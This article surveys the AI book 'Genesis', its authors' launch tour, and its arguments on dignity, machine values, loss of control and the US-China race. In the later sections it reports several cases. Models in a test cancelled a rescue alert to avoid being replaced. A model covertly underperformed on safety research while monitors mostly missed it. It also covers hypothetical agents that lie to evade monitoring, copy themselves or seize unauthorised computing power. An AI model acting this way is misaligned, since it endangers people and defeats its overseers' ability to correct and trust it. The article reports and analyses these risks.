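# The launch of "Genesis", the AI book by Henry Kissinger, Eric Schmidt and Craig Mundie

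## What is "Genesis", and how was it launched?

*Genesis: Artificial Intelligence, Hope, and the Human Spirit* is a book about what artificial intelligence (AI) may do to politics, war, science and people's sense of themselves. Its authors are Henry Kissinger, the former US secretary of state; Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google; and Craig Mundie, the former head of research and strategy at Microsoft. Little, Brown published it on 19 November 2024. Kissinger had died in November 2023, aged 100, so Schmidt and Mundie presented the book in talks, television interviews and podcasts that continued into May 2025.

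### The three authors

Kissinger was born in Germany in 1923 and served in the US Army during the Second World War. He taught history and government at Harvard for two decades, then became national security adviser and secretary of state under Presidents Nixon and Ford. He won the Nobel Peace Prize. According to Little, Brown's August 2024 announcement of *Genesis*, presidents and other leaders kept seeking his advice until his death.

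Princeton University's *Eric Schmidt ’76 shares AI insights in McCosh 50 book launch conversation* recounts that Schmidt took every computer-related class in the engineering school, when Princeton had no computer science department, and worked on the Unix operating system as an intern at Bell Labs. He joined Google's founders in 2001 and led the company for a decade. In 2021 he founded the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a non-profit that works to keep the United States ahead in AI. He and his wife Wendy later set up Schmidt Sciences, which supports research.

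Mundie joined Microsoft in 1992 and retired in 2014 as its chief research and strategy officer. He sat on a telecommunications security council under three presidents and on Barack Obama's council of science advisers. By the time of the book he ran his own consultancy, still advised Microsoft on quantum computing and cybersecurity, and invested in startups, some of them in AI. The notices for two of his talks, Planet Word's *Genesis* (2024) and CSIS's *Book Launch* (2024), also describe him as an adviser to OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, a role that Little, Brown's biography of him doesn't mention.

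### How Kissinger came to AI

Schmidt said in SCSP's *Episode 1*, a podcast from his own non-profit, that he and Kissinger became friends after meeting at a Bilderberg conference, a private gathering of politicians and business leaders. Kissinger asked him how Google worked and why its results were so bad. In Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Eric Schmidt ’76, Former Google CEO, Talks About the Future of AI*, the complaint was about Google's results for Kissinger himself. Schmidt invited him to the company, and in 2008 Kissinger told the staff that Google was a threat to civilisation. Schmidt remembers that the staff were delighted to be thought so important.

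Kissinger turned to AI some years later. In December 2024, Schmidt said in PBS's *Are We Ready for the AI Revolution?* (2024) that Kissinger had started working on it almost ten years before, because he thought technologists like Schmidt should not be making these decisions. Schmidt agreed, saying that nobody who built social media had foreseen its effects on young people or politics, but that some non-technical colleagues might have.

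This grew partly out of Kissinger's older concerns. He had been thinking about the nature of reality "since before we were born", Schmidt recalled in Michigan Public's *6 unsettling thoughts Google's former CEO has about artificial intelligence* (2025), and he spent part of his last years on how technology might distort people's grasp of it. Kissinger also likened the problems of AI to those of the early Cold War, a period from his own career, according to Citadel Securities' *Eric Schmidt on the AI Challenge* (2025), an account of a talk to the financial firm's staff. He acted on the comparison. At 100, he was trying to start talks between the United States and China on limiting AI arms, the Nixon Foundation (2025) reports from a talk by Schmidt.

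At the same talk, Schmidt claimed that "none of us" were discussing what AI would do to governance, society and identity until Kissinger took up the subject. That may be true of the executives around him, but not of the wider field, where the philosopher Nick Bostrom had published *Superintelligence*, a book on controlling very capable machines, in 2014.

### From "The Age of AI" to "Genesis"

Kissinger and Schmidt published their first book on AI, *The Age of AI: And Our Human Future*, in 2021 with Daniel Huttenlocher, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In an interview about that book, GZERO Media's *We have to control AI before it controls us*, Schmidt asked how people were going to coexist with this kind of intelligence, the question that "Genesis" later took up.

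Kissinger, Schmidt and Daniel Huttenlocher finished their earlier book, *The Age of AI*, before OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, so they could write only about GPT-3, an earlier language model. Schmidt told the SCSP audience that they had got most things right but thought an update was due. Mundie replaced Huttenlocher as the third author, and the update became a different argument, about what happens when everyone has a "polymath in your pocket", their phrase for AI that gives each person expert ability in every field.

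Little, Brown dates the collaboration to the last year of Kissinger's life. 92NY's *Eric Schmidt and Craig Mundie in Conversation with David Rubenstein*, the notice for a talk in New York, promised an account of working with him in his final days. Ylli Bajraktari, who runs SCSP, mentioned on the podcast that he had sat in on some of the sessions. After Kissinger died, Schmidt and Mundie saw the manuscript through to print. The title page of *Genesis* (Kissinger, Mundie and Schmidt, 2024) also credits the book as "with Eleanor Runde", which the publisher's announcement omits, and Kissinger's estate shares the copyright with Schmidt and Mundie. No chapter bears an individual author's name, so readers cannot tell from the contents page which arguments are Kissinger's, and remarks that Schmidt or Mundie made on tour are safer to treat as their own.

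According to its contents page, "Genesis" opens with a foreword by the historian Niall Ferguson, a memorial to Kissinger and an introduction. Three parts follow, two of them with titles taken from the biblical book of Genesis.

- Part I, "In the Beginning", has three chapters: "Discovery", "The Brain" and "Reality".
- Part II, "The Four Branches", has four: "Politics", "Security", "Prosperity" and "Science".
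- Part III, "The Tree of Life", consists of a single chapter, "Strategy", followed by a short conclusion.

Part II, the middle section, fills about a hundred of the roughly 215 pages between the introduction and the notes. "Strategy" is the longest chapter, though, at about thirty pages, and it is the main basis for the publisher's promise of a strategy for "navigating the age of AI".

A few technical terms recur in the book and the interviews. *Alignment* means making an AI system's goals and behavior match what people value. An *agent* is an AI system that chooses and carries out the many steps of a task itself. *Artificial general intelligence*, or AGI, is AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. *Superintelligence* is AI more capable than any human.

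Schmidt took more trouble to explain the agent than the others. He asked the SCSP audience to imagine an agent that starts up in their room with an order to turn on certain lights. It has not learned what the controls do, so it tries them. It turns off the heating, starts the air conditioning, locks the doors and turns on the wrong lights before it finds the right ones, and it stores what it has learned. Because an agent has to learn each thing only once, people can chain several together. His second example was an order to arrange a farm with a three-bedroom house outside McLean, Virginia, within a budget. The agents would survey the available land, check the building code, negotiate a price, reject the architect's drawings in favour of their own, put the work out to bid and monitor the construction.

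### The launch

Promotion began before the book went on sale. On 14 November Schmidt talked for an hour and 51 minutes with the podcaster Steven Bartlett on The Diary Of CEO's *Ex Google CEO* (2024). Four days later he appeared at Harvard IOP's *Genesis*, a public forum that the political scientist Graham Allison chaired at Harvard's Institute of Politics. On publication day Axios premiered a video in which the authors set out their main ideas, and Schmidt and Mundie spoke at a lunchtime event in New York, the Paley Center for Media's *Eric Schmidt and Craig Mundie* (2024). Only members of the centre's Media Council could attend, and membership required a donation of at least $3,250. Kissinger had sat on the centre's board.

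The following evening's talk was at Princeton, where students and townspeople had taken all the tickets within hours. The first 250 people through the door got a free copy of the book, and the university streamed the talk online. Schmidt told the audience that he and his co-authors had written the book to get everybody thinking about these questions early, which the makers of social media had failed to do.

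After that the two men mostly worked apart, and Schmidt took the broadcast interviews. He appeared on Prof G Media's *The Risks and Opportunities of an AI Future* (2024) with the business commentator Scott Galloway, on 3 Takeaways' *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt on AI* (2024), and on The Don Lemon Show's *Eric Schmidt on the Future of A.I., Journalism, & Reparations* (2024). On television he spoke to Fareed Zakaria on CNN (2024), Walter Isaacson on PBS, and George Stephanopoulos in ABC News' *Chinese AI technology has caught up at a ‘remarkable’ speed* (2024). SCSP's *Episode 1* (2025) followed in January.

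Mundie promoted the book at universities, policy institutes and public venues. The Belfer Center's *A Conversation with Dr. Craig Mundie*, at Harvard, was off the record and open only to holders of a university ID. Planet Word, a language museum in Washington, held a free event with a book signing. In San Francisco, he appeared with OpenAI's chief executive in the Commonwealth Club's *Craig Mundie with Sam Altman* (2024). In late January, he spoke in Oxford at the HAI Lab's *Ethics in AI Colloquium* (2025), where the laboratory's director, Philipp Koralus, hosted him, according to Lang's *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium*. He spoke in London the next day at LSE's *Genesis* (2025). The last of these events was Town Hall Seattle's *Artificial Intelligence, Hope, and the Human Spirit* (2025), in May. He also gave press interviews, including one on publication day that Salvi (2024) wrote up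 for the magazine *Entrepreneur* in *Machines Are Surpassing Humans in Intelligence*.

| Date | Speaker | Host or interviewer | Venue or programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 November 2024 | Schmidt | Steven Bartlett | The Diary Of A CEO (podcast) |
| 18 November 2024 | Schmidt | Graham Allison | Harvard IOP, JFK Jr. Forum |
| 19 November 2024 | Schmidt and Mundie | Paley Media Council | Paley Center for Media, New York |
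| 20 November 2024 | Schmidt | Jen Rexford, provost | Princeton University |
| 21 November 2024 | Mundie | Michael McQuade | Belfer Center, Harvard |
| 21 November 2024 | Schmidt | Scott Galloway | Prof G Media, *The Prof G Pod* |
| 22 November 2024 | Mundie | Thomas Friedman | Planet Word, Washington |
| 23 November 2024 | Schmidt | Lynn Thoman | 3 Takeaways (podcast) |
| 24 November 2024 | Schmidt | Fareed Zakaria | CNN, *GPS* |
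| 5 December 2024 | Schmidt | Don Lemon | The Don Lemon Show |
| 9 December 2024 | Mundie | John Hamre | CSIS, Washington |
| 12 December 2024 | Mundie | Sam Altman | Commonwealth Club, San Francisco |
| 13 December 2024 | Schmidt | Walter Isaacson | PBS, *Amanpour and Company* |
| 15 December 2024 | Schmidt | George Stephanopoulos | ABC News, *This Week* |
| 8 January 2025 (release) | Schmidt | Ylli Bajraktari | SCSP, *Memos to the President* |
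| 29 January 2025 | Mundie | Philipp Koralus | HAI Lab, Jesus College, Oxford |
| 30 January 2025 | Mundie | Mairéad Pratschke | LSE, London |
| 4 March 2025 | Schmidt | Frank Gannon | Nixon Foundation, Nixon Library |
| 7 May 2025 | Mundie | Jim Heath | Town Hall Seattle |
| Date not listed | Schmidt and Mundie | David Rubenstein | 92NY, New York |

Schmidt gave all eight of the broadcast and podcast interviews in the table, while all seven of Mundie's solo appearances were before invited or ticketed audiences. By the time Bajraktari interviewed Schmidt, the questions had become familiar. Bajraktari had Google's Gemini model review the recent interviews on YouTube, and it grouped the questions into seven categories.

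### The hosts and their ties to the authors

Several of the people who interviewed the authors had worked with or for them. Zakaria told CNN's viewers at the outset that he was a senior adviser for Schmidt's philanthropic ventures. He had also endorsed the book, and Little, Brown's announcement includes his praise alongside that of Isaacson, the economist Larry Summers, and Microsoft's co-founder Bill Gates and chief executive Satya Nadella.

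Isaacson had known Schmidt for years. He reminded Schmidt on air that they had served together on the Defense Innovation Board, a Pentagon advisory panel that Schmidt chaired, and that they had first discussed AI with Kissinger when all three were in China. Neither mentioned that Isaacson had endorsed the book. Bajraktari had the closest ties to Schmidt. He runs an organisation that Schmidt founded and chairs, and he opened by saying that he had worked for Schmidt for almost six years.

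Mundie had advised OpenAI, the company Altman headed. CSIS, the Washington think tank, listed him as "Advisor, OpenAI" on 9 December, but the Commonwealth Club's notice for his 12 December event with Altman mentioned his consultancy and his old Microsoft title, not OpenAI. Friedman, the *New York Times* columnist who interviewed him at Planet Word, was a longtime friend. The Freeman Spogli Institute's *Entering a New Era of Human Civilization*, which describes a later event at Stanford, puts the friendship at 25 years and mentions an opinion article they wrote together. Mundie is also on the board of the Institute for Systems Biology, which co-presented the Seattle talk.

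Friendly hosts sometimes asked hard questions. Zakaria mostly invited Schmidt to explain his warnings, but pushed back once, replying "But that sounds good" when Schmidt said the world was not ready for a polymath in every pocket. Isaacson, despite his ties, asked whether technologists like Schmidt should be making such decisions at all. "Genesis" ends by expressing confidence that people can give machines the goodness in humanity, and Isaacson asked Schmidt whether he was sure that all of humanity had it.

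## What does the book say about human dignity and human values in machines?

The authors think that once everyone carries an AI with expertise in many fields, people will no longer be the most intelligent actors on Earth. People may come to accept conclusions they can't check. The authors therefore want a shared idea of human dignity to guide what engineers build, and they want people to start defining it now.

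### From polymaths to unexplained authority

Schmidt told Isaacson in a PBS interview that within a few years everyone would carry "90 percent of Leonardo da Vinci" in a pocket, along with 90 percent of the greatest physicists and chemists. The figure is rhetorical. He argued that a few polymaths have changed the course of history, and no society has had to cope with everyone having that power of discovery. Some of the people who get it will be "really, really evil", he told Michigan Public. He added that a political leader could use the same systems to promise everything to everyone, with a message tailored to each person.

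Mundie put more weight on what the machines can do than on what their owners can. In Marketplace's *Reimagining the long-term alignment of human and AI advancements* (2025), he predicted that the machines would have a breadth of knowledge that no person or group will ever reach. He expected them to help solve problems in ways nobody can yet imagine. The drawback was that "we won't understand it all", which implies that people who use these machines will not become polymaths themselves.

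Kissinger, Schmidt and Mundie ask readers to prepare for a time when humans are no longer "the only or even the principal actors on our planet", a line that The Washington Times (2024) quoted from an advance copy. Schmidt said on PBS that people are used to being top dog and risk becoming the dog to their computers.

Patients already accept diagnoses that they cannot check, but another doctor can check them. If a machine's answers prove reliable and no human can follow how it arrived at them, people must either take them on trust or give up the benefit. *Genesis* warns that this could "catalyze a return to a premodern acceptance of unexplained authority", a line Publishers Weekly quoted in its review. Schmidt told Michigan Public that the authors worried most that people might turn the new intelligence into a religion or go to war against it.

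Kissinger once asked an AI model to design a new religion that would spread rapidly, according to a story Schmidt told at the Nixon Library, which the lawyer Losey retells in *Henry Kissinger and His Last Book*. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, had invited Kissinger to put a question to one of its models. Its detailed plan astonished Kissinger, and Schmidt believes this was when he fully understood how powerful AI was.

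### What the authors mean by dignity

Kissinger's interest in dignity was much older than his interest in AI. His Harvard undergraduate thesis was partly about Immanuel Kant, the eighteenth-century philosopher who held that nobody may treat a person merely as a means to an end. In April 1945, as a 21-year-old soldier, he helped liberate the Ahlem concentration camp in Germany, and he wrote in his journal that the prisoners "barely looked human". Losey and Schmidt both regard this as a turning point in his life. *The Challenge of Being Human in the Age of AI*, an essay Kissinger and Schmidt later wrote with Huttenlocher, calls for a middle course between deferring to AI and resisting it, in which people shape AI with human values, including human dignity and moral agency.

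That essay left dignity undefined in its call to action. *Genesis* attempts a definition, which a blog post, *DEFINING HUMANITY* (2025), reproduces. The book attributes dignity to creatures who are "born vulnerable and mortal", and therefore full of insecurity and fear, but who despite their natural inclinations "can and do exercise their freedom" to choose their own conception of good over their own conception of evil. It adds that those who can achieve dignity should do so, and that those who do deserve special respect.

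*Genesis* begins with Kant, for whom any being capable of moral reasoning has inherent worth, but ends by defining dignity as something a person has to earn. Since a person who is conscious but unresponsive can't make choices, the book suggests that dignity, once earned, is kept. This covers a patient who made moral choices earlier in life, but not a newborn baby or someone whose disability has always ruled such choices out. The definition also refers to each person's own conception of good, so a sincere fanatic can meet it. *Genesis* concedes that the definition is imperfect and cites the philosopher Arthur Schopenhauer, who called dignity "the shibboleth of all perplexed and empty-headed moralists".

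Genesis still defends its definition of dignity as useful. Without an agreed definition, people could not agree on when someone was using AI to violate dignity, or on whether a machine might fully stand in for a human being. Because the definition includes freedom, the authors think society may expect people to keep making conscious choices, and may even insist on it. In the chapter on prosperity, they worry that a large share of humanity could become "primarily passive consumers of AI-generated content", a line Losey quotes. This worry explains why they treat passivity as a moral failing and not just a waste of talent.

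Genesis answers "likely not" to the question of whether an AI system could have dignity. It argues that AIs are not born and do not die, feel neither insecurity nor fear, and have no natural inclinations or individuality that would make a conception of good or evil their own. A future system may tell jokes, show emotion and recount its personal history, but the book says people should regard it as they regard a character in literature. Hamlet, for example, is a special combination of words. He can't feel his stomach turn, and he can't make a new choice because he is trapped inside his play.

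Requiring birth and death excludes machines by definition, whatever they might turn out to feel. The claim about fear is empirical, but the authors offer no test for it. Hamlet is a poor comparison in one respect, since his lines are fixed and an AI system responds to situations nobody scripted. In *AI Will Transform the World*, Mundie told Thoman that machines were gaining agency, which he explained as the ability to make decisions and act on them. The authors do allow that an AI that is plainly not human might still belong to "a separate, similarly dignified category", with a right to equal treatment of its own kind.

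Goa (2026), in *Anthropic Bans Cruelty to Claude, Still Won’t Say What It Protects*, reported that in October 2026 Anthropic banned "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" towards its Claude models in extreme cases, though the company says it is unsure whether they have moral status. Three weeks earlier, Microsoft's head of AI, Suleyman (2026), had argued in *A warning about ‘model welfare’* that AIs feel nothing, a view much like that of *Genesis*. He also argued that training AIs to think they might be conscious could make them impossible to control.

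### Coexistence or coevolution

The central question of the "Strategy" chapter, which Losey quotes, is "Will we become more like them, or will they become more like us?" *Genesis* uses two terms for the possible answers. In *coexistence*, people and AI live side by side, and engineers make the machines fit human rules. In *coevolution*, people and AI change together, possibly through brain implants or genetic engineering of humans.

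*Genesis* points out that work on joining people to machines has already begun. A brain-computer interface links the brain's electrical signals directly to a device, so that a person can operate equipment by thought. Hereditary engineering would go much further than an implant of this kind, which alters one person. A society would redesign the genes of some of its members so that they and their descendants could work better with AI.

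*Genesis* gives several reasons against upgrading human biology. Humanity could "split into multiple lines, some infinitely more powerful than others". If AI supplied the improvements, people would come to depend on a "foreign" intelligence in both body and mind, and it would be harder to tell where the person ended and the machine began. The upgrades might also limit people more than their present biology does. A split would also hurt the book's effort to define dignity in a way that most of humanity can rally behind, because such a definition is harder to imagine once some people inherit far greater abilities than the rest.

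Genesis therefore calls extreme human self-redesign "generally undesirable" and prefers making machines more human "while we are able". To do that, people need to understand their own nature better and find ways to encode what they learn.

*Genesis* objects to the order and timing of coevolution more than to coevolution itself. It calls "premature coevolution" reckless, but elsewhere describes coevolution as a long-term project. Mundie was less guarded in conversation with Thoman. He said that AI is a new species, that people are coexisting with it now, and that they are "ultimately headed towards some long-term period of co-evolution". He also said that human brains can't match the machines' range, "at least currently". According to *From 'Genesis' to Reality*, a summary by ISB, which co-hosted his Seattle talk, he again discussed coexistence and coevolution there as possible phases of one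 relationship. His remarks more readily suggest that some merging with machines is on its way, while *Genesis* could be read as advising people to hold off.

### Different rules for different societies

If machines are to become more like people, somebody has to decide which people they should resemble. The authors do not believe that good and evil are self-evident or that any culture should dictate the morality of machines on which another culture relies. In a passage quoted by The Washington Times, Genesis proposes that machines learn a different set of rules for each country, covering law, morals, religion and informal custom. Ideally, they would also learn different rules for each user, task and situation, "within baseline constraints". The authors expect the engineering to be hard and the moral design to be much harder.

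Schmidt sounded less pluralist on PBS. He said the systems "we use" should reflect "American and western liberal values", and he named freedom of thought, freedom of expression and dignity. Although this is compatible with each country's machines following that country's rules, he said it while arguing that the West must win a contest with China, and he called Chinese restrictions on speech "horrific".

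Mundie worked on what written rules for AI leave out. At Mundie's Oxford talk, Lang reports, Professor Christopher Summerfield argued that human norms and conscience are rooted in human senses and instincts. This raised the question of how anyone could teach those values to a rule-following machine without those senses and instincts. In answer, Mundie proposed anchoring the limits on AI in *doxa*, anthropology's term for the basic assumptions that a society runs on and its members rarely put into words.

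In *The one danger that should unite the US and China*, a 2025 *New York Times* column that draws heavily on Mundie's thinking, Friedman describes how this might work. Every AI-enabled device would contain a "trust adjudicator", an AI referee that checks each action before the device carries it out. The referee would first apply the country's written laws. Where no law covers the action, it would apply doxa: honesty, fairness, respect for human life, and treating others as one would wish to be treated.

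Mundie and some colleagues had tried a small version about six months before the column appeared. They used 200 fables from two countries to train a language model in simple moral reasoning, much as parents use stories to teach a child who knows nothing of legal codes. Friedman's example of such a story is George Washington admitting that he chopped down the cherry tree. Mundie said the experiment showed promise. The column gives no test results and does not name the countries, so it shows little more than that someone has tried the idea.

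It also doesn't answer Summerfield. Fables can show a machine how people judge, but they can't give it fear or vulnerability, which *Genesis* itself says machines lack and human dignity requires. The book comes close to this difficulty when it discusses mercy. It asks whether a machine might absorb something that nobody can formally teach it, but leaves the question open.

Friedman's examples of written law are theft, murder, fraud and identity theft, which the United States and China both forbid. The scheme has more trouble with speech, where their laws conflict. Suppose a writer in Chicago and a writer in Shanghai ask the same AI system to help with an article attacking China's leaders. If they work separately, the system applies local law, so it helps the writer in Chicago and refuses the one in Shanghai. If they share one document, it has to choose which law to apply. Applying Chinese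 law to the whole text would censor the writer in Chicago, and applying American law would break the rules in Shanghai. Doxa can't resolve the conflict, because the referee consults it only when written law doesn't cover the case.

If the baseline constraints include dignity, and dignity means the freedom to act on one's own conception of good, then the system should arguably help both writers. But then one culture's reading of dignity would overrule another country's law, which *Genesis* says no culture should expect to do. If local law comes first, as it does in Friedman's account, dignity is no longer a baseline constraint. Kissinger, Schmidt and Mundie would have to give up either that constraint or some of the pluralism, and whether the Shanghai writer gets help depends on which they give up.

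Koralus, the director of the Oxford laboratory, objected that Mundie seemed to favour a single AI that would combine everyone's wisdom and values. Koralus argued that collective intelligence comes from many independent people adapting to one another, and he preferred a society of "philosopher-citizens", each with a personal AI adviser. Mundie agreed that a single philosopher-king machine was unlikely to emerge without rivals, but he still wanted technical controls to police the others. Both men could accept personal advisers, but they would disagree once those controls had to enforce somebody's law.

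### Can people give machines human goodness?

When Isaacson questioned the book's closing confidence in humanity's "intrinsic goodness", Schmidt accepted that some people are truly evil but said most are well-meaning social creatures who want their neighbours to do well. He saw no reason why engineers could not put those rules into computers. He mentioned, without naming it, a company that had trained its model on a constitution, a written set of principles. Anthropic is the company best known for this method. Schmidt added that humans decide how to train these systems and examine them afterwards for "really horrific rough edges".

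The authors are much warier in the passage that The Washington Times quotes. They write that training an AI to understand people and then "sitting back and hoping that it respects us" seems neither safe nor likely to succeed.

The two statements can both be true, since it may be possible to give machines good values and still be foolish to assume that it has worked. The authors reject complacency. But Schmidt's answer to Isaacson rested on the claim that "these systems are under our control", and in the same passage of the book the authors write that people can't count on tactical human control over the long run. His reassurance fits the chatbots of December 2024 better than the superior machines in *Genesis*.

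Later evidence favours the warning. Friedman's column cites a Bloomberg article on tests by researchers working with Anthropic. The researchers told leading AI models that an executive planned to replace them, and then that he lay unconscious in a server room with dangerously little oxygen. More than half of the models cancelled the rescue alert, despite instructions to cancel only false alarms, and explained that this would keep them from being wiped. The researchers had contrived the emergency, so the test is weak evidence of how often this would happen in ordinary use. Still, the models that cancelled the alert understood the executive's situation well enough to reason about it, and that understanding did not lead them to protect him.

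### Mundie's case for philosophers and symbiosis

On publication day Mundie told Salvi that Kissinger used to ask, "Where are the philosophers?" Mundie said that scientists and philosophers had worked together in the Renaissance, and that technology companies needed that partnership again. His goal was a symbiosis in which AI extends what people can do and both sides benefit.

Mundie came to the subject through his work with Altman and others at OpenAI, which he told Marketplace had begun about six years before the interview. He kept asking them what alignment meant over the long term, and he and a few of them concluded that achieving it would require another AI to govern AI. Mundie then spent about four years on a broader plan, parts of which went into *Genesis*, and some of the group built prototypes. He was therefore promoting his own work when he told interviewers that guidelines written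 by humans would not be enough. He also told Thoman that society should set binding requirements on AI behaviour, because leaving the choice to each developer would not produce the outcome people want.

Mundie's plan fits awkwardly with the book's warnings about unexplained authority. He told Marketplace that people must learn to trust AI as much as they come to trust other humans. But people rely on shared instincts and long experience to judge one another, and few could check the rulings of an AI referee that weighs laws and customs too complex for humans to reconcile. Mundie would presumably reply that people choose what they train it on, a kind of control that he told Thoman they have "at least for the time being".

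He was still developing the idea more than a year after the launch. In January 2026, he and Friedman presented a technical and normative framework for trust in AI at Stanford. According to the Internet Society, the framework had become part of a new research initiative across several departments there.

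## What did the authors say about losing control of AI and the race with China?

Mundie's plan for an AI referee assumes that people will still be able to impose rules on machines. Schmidt spent much of the launch describing how people might lose that ability. He expected the danger to come from *recursive self-improvement*, in which each version of an AI system helps design a better one. He also wanted the United States to reach that point before China, which is hard to reconcile with his warnings.

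### From agents to AI scientists

Schmidt gave his fullest account in SCSP's *A Conversation with Dr. Eric Schmidt*. It begins with agents and moves on to automated programmers and mathematicians. He singled out programming and mathematics because a machine can practise them without a human teacher. A programming language has few verbs to learn, and programming has a clear *objective function*, the measure of success that training pushes an AI system to increase. The system writes code, tests it and changes whatever fails until the code works. A mathematical proof is either valid or invalid, and mathematicians can check it in Lean, an open-source tool that Schmidt has helped to fund.

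He expected "super programmers" within a year or two. A mathematician at a dinner on AI safety had told him that a machine better than the best human mathematicians was a year away, a prediction he called "pretty aggressive".

AI scientists, systems that do AI research themselves, come next. A leading company might have a thousand people working on AI. Schmidt argued that if it could add a million artificial researchers, progress would become much faster. In ABC News' *'This Week' Transcript 12-15-24* (2024), he said he thought this could begin in the next year or two. He told PBS that superintelligence would probably appear within a decade.

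The weakest part of this account is the inference that a million researchers would make progress much faster. A machine can check code and proofs quickly, but testing an idea for a better AI system often means training one, which takes chips, electricity and time. Schmidt told the SCSP audience that the race demanded "an infinite amount of energy", the best chips and investors who would put $10 billion into a data centre with no customers. If these are in short supply, many of the million researchers would be waiting for computers. They might also find ways to get more from the same chips, so progress could still speed up, but Schmidt didn't estimate by how much.

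### Three warning signs

On CNN's *Fareed Zakaria GPS* (2024), Schmidt said that a future system built around curiosity and the pursuit of power might start to set its own objective functions. It could decide that learning everything mattered most, and then lie about what it was doing so that nobody could monitor it. He named three "trigger points":

- The system begins to learn on its own.
- Agents begin to talk to each other in a non-human language, so people can't see what they are doing.
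- The system makes copies of itself without asking a human for permission.

An operator could watch for the second and third. The first needs a sharper definition, because machines had been learning without human examples for years. AlphaGo, the Google system that Schmidt watched play a Go champion in Seoul in 2016, had improved partly by playing against itself. At Harvard six days earlier, Schmidt had put the limit more generally, speaking of a boundary beyond which "we don't know what they are doing, and we should stop", according to Russia Matters' *AI in the Context of Great Power Competition* (2024).

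People could also lose control in a more ordinary way. In *Why Kissinger Worried About AI*, a November 2025 essay for *TIME*, Schmidt imagined a business owner who leaves an agent running overnight to improve a supply chain. The agent works out that it must keep running and needs more computing power. By dawn it has used far more company resources than the owner authorised. It could do this without copying itself or inventing a language, so an operator watching only for those signs would miss it.

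OpenAI reported in "Covert underperformance on safety research tasks" (November 2026) that one of its models did worse work on some safety research without disclosing it, and that the company's monitors mostly missed this.

Schmidt told Zakaria that he worried more about evil people using AI than about killer robots. After the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap and capable model in January 2025, he described the danger to Michigan Public as "a problem of proliferation". DeepSeek had published the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so anyone could run and alter it. Schmidt had told the SCSP audience that companies train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but that users of an open model can remove those guardrails fairly easily.

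### "Unplugging" a self-improving system

Schmidt made his best-known remark of the tour on ABC on 15 December 2024, when he told George Stephanopoulos that once a system can improve itself, "we need to seriously think about unplugging it". Stephanopoulos asked whether such a system could counter the attempt. Schmidt replied, speaking metaphorically, that "in theory, we better have somebody with the hand on the plug".

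That reply doesn't answer the objection, because having someone ready to pull the plug helps only if the system hasn't copied itself elsewhere (Schmidt's third warning sign) or persuaded that person to leave it running. Confino (2024), in *Ex–Google CEO Eric Schmidt warns that when AI starts to self-improve*, made the remark sound more like a plan. The *Fortune* article presented it as a call for a possible kill switch and added that humans must ensure the AI can't resist a shutdown. Stephanopoulos had raised that same problem, and Schmidt had offered no solution.

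Two days earlier, Isaacson had asked Schmidt on PBS about kill switches, and Schmidt was sure that "we're going to have them". But his example was a red button that disconnects a house from the internet when an enemy is using the network to attack it. Such a button would do little to stop an AI system running in a distant data centre.

His other safeguard was a second AI system to watch the first, because he thought humans wouldn't be able to police AI themselves. The idea resembles Mundie's AI referee and has the same weakness, since few people could check the second system's judgements.

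Marketplace's interviewer pointed out to Mundie that *Genesis* prefers a world with no AGI to one with even a single AGI that is not aligned with humans. Mundie replied that shutting AI down was "a lost cause" unless every actor on the planet complied. According to The Spectator's review, *Genesis* also accepts that research will continue because of the money, ego and power at stake.

### Why Schmidt thought America had to win

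Schmidt argued for racing because he thought whoever got AI scientists first would improve faster than everyone else, and a rival who reached the same stage later would stay behind. The leader could design new batteries and energy sources, or find flaws in an enemy's financial system that no human had noticed. He told the SCSP audience that Europe lacked the power, money and people to compete, which left the United States and China. He used "winning" to mean staying ahead of China, not breaking it.

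He was less consistent about how long a lead would last. At SCSP, he expected the winner to have a monopoly on innovation "for some amount of time". On PBS, he said some people thought it could last for decades, then added, "We just don't know."

His estimate of China's position also changed in almost every interview. He had once put the United States two years ahead.

| Date | Where | Schmidt's estimate |
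|---|---|---|
| 18 November 2024 | Harvard | China is close and catching up rapidly |
| 24 November 2024 | CNN | The two-year American lead "looks like it's over" |
| 13 December 2024 | PBS | China is "very close to our top models" |
| 15 December 2024 | ABC News | China "has caught up in the last six months" |
| Released January 2025 | SCSP | China has "caught up", but is also "six months behind" |

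"Caught up" and "six months behind" are meaningfully different claims if even a few months could grow into a large advantage, as Schmidt had told the Harvard audience. His evidence was also mostly anecdotal. He told CNN that China had released three strong models in a month, and told SCSP that a company he funds was using Chinese models because they were better than American ones.

China's progress also counts against the idea of a lasting lead. By Schmidt's own account, China had closed most of a two-year gap in about a year, despite American restrictions on the chips it could buy. Schmidt could reply that no country yet had AI scientists and that catching up would be much harder once one did. That is possible, but China had been catching up in the only race he could observe.

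### The balance of power

Kissinger, Schmidt and Mundie (2024) were much less sure that anyone could win in *War and Peace in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, an essay published in *Foreign Affairs* that November. They begin with the balance of power, the shifting arrangement that keeps any one state from dominating the rest. They think it has lasted partly because the states were equals. If some states adopt advanced AI sooner than others, or AI systems become independent political and military actors, the result could be "a new, uncharted disequilibrium".

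The essay then describes a security dilemma, in which each side's attempts to protect itself make the other side less safe. A government that obtained superintelligence might first want to stop anyone else from getting it, and would assume that its rivals had the same idea. It could use AI to sabotage their research, much as the Stuxnet computer worm damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges. It could also flood a rival country with false stories to turn its public against AI.

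Secrecy would make this worse. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on fission, and worked out that the United States was building an atomic bomb. The authors expect AI developers to stop publishing too, or even to publish false research to hide their progress. Governments that can't tell how far ahead or behind they are would assume the worst and "prioritize speed and secrecy over safety".

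The essay also says that any advantage "as ordinarily calculated may be illusory", because a single breakthrough could reverse the order. Schmidt published this in the same month that he was telling audiences how much a few months' lead could matter.

### Can a country win the race and stop at the boundary?

Schmidt described the race as one to build AI scientists that can improve AI. He also told ABC that people should think about pulling the plug at about that point. By his reasoning, a country that stopped there alone would let whoever continued take the lead. A country far ahead could pause without losing its lead, but he believed that the United States no longer had one. On PBS he said he wanted innovation to proceed "as quickly as we can", and he said of possible harm to privacy, "We'll deal with that if it happens."

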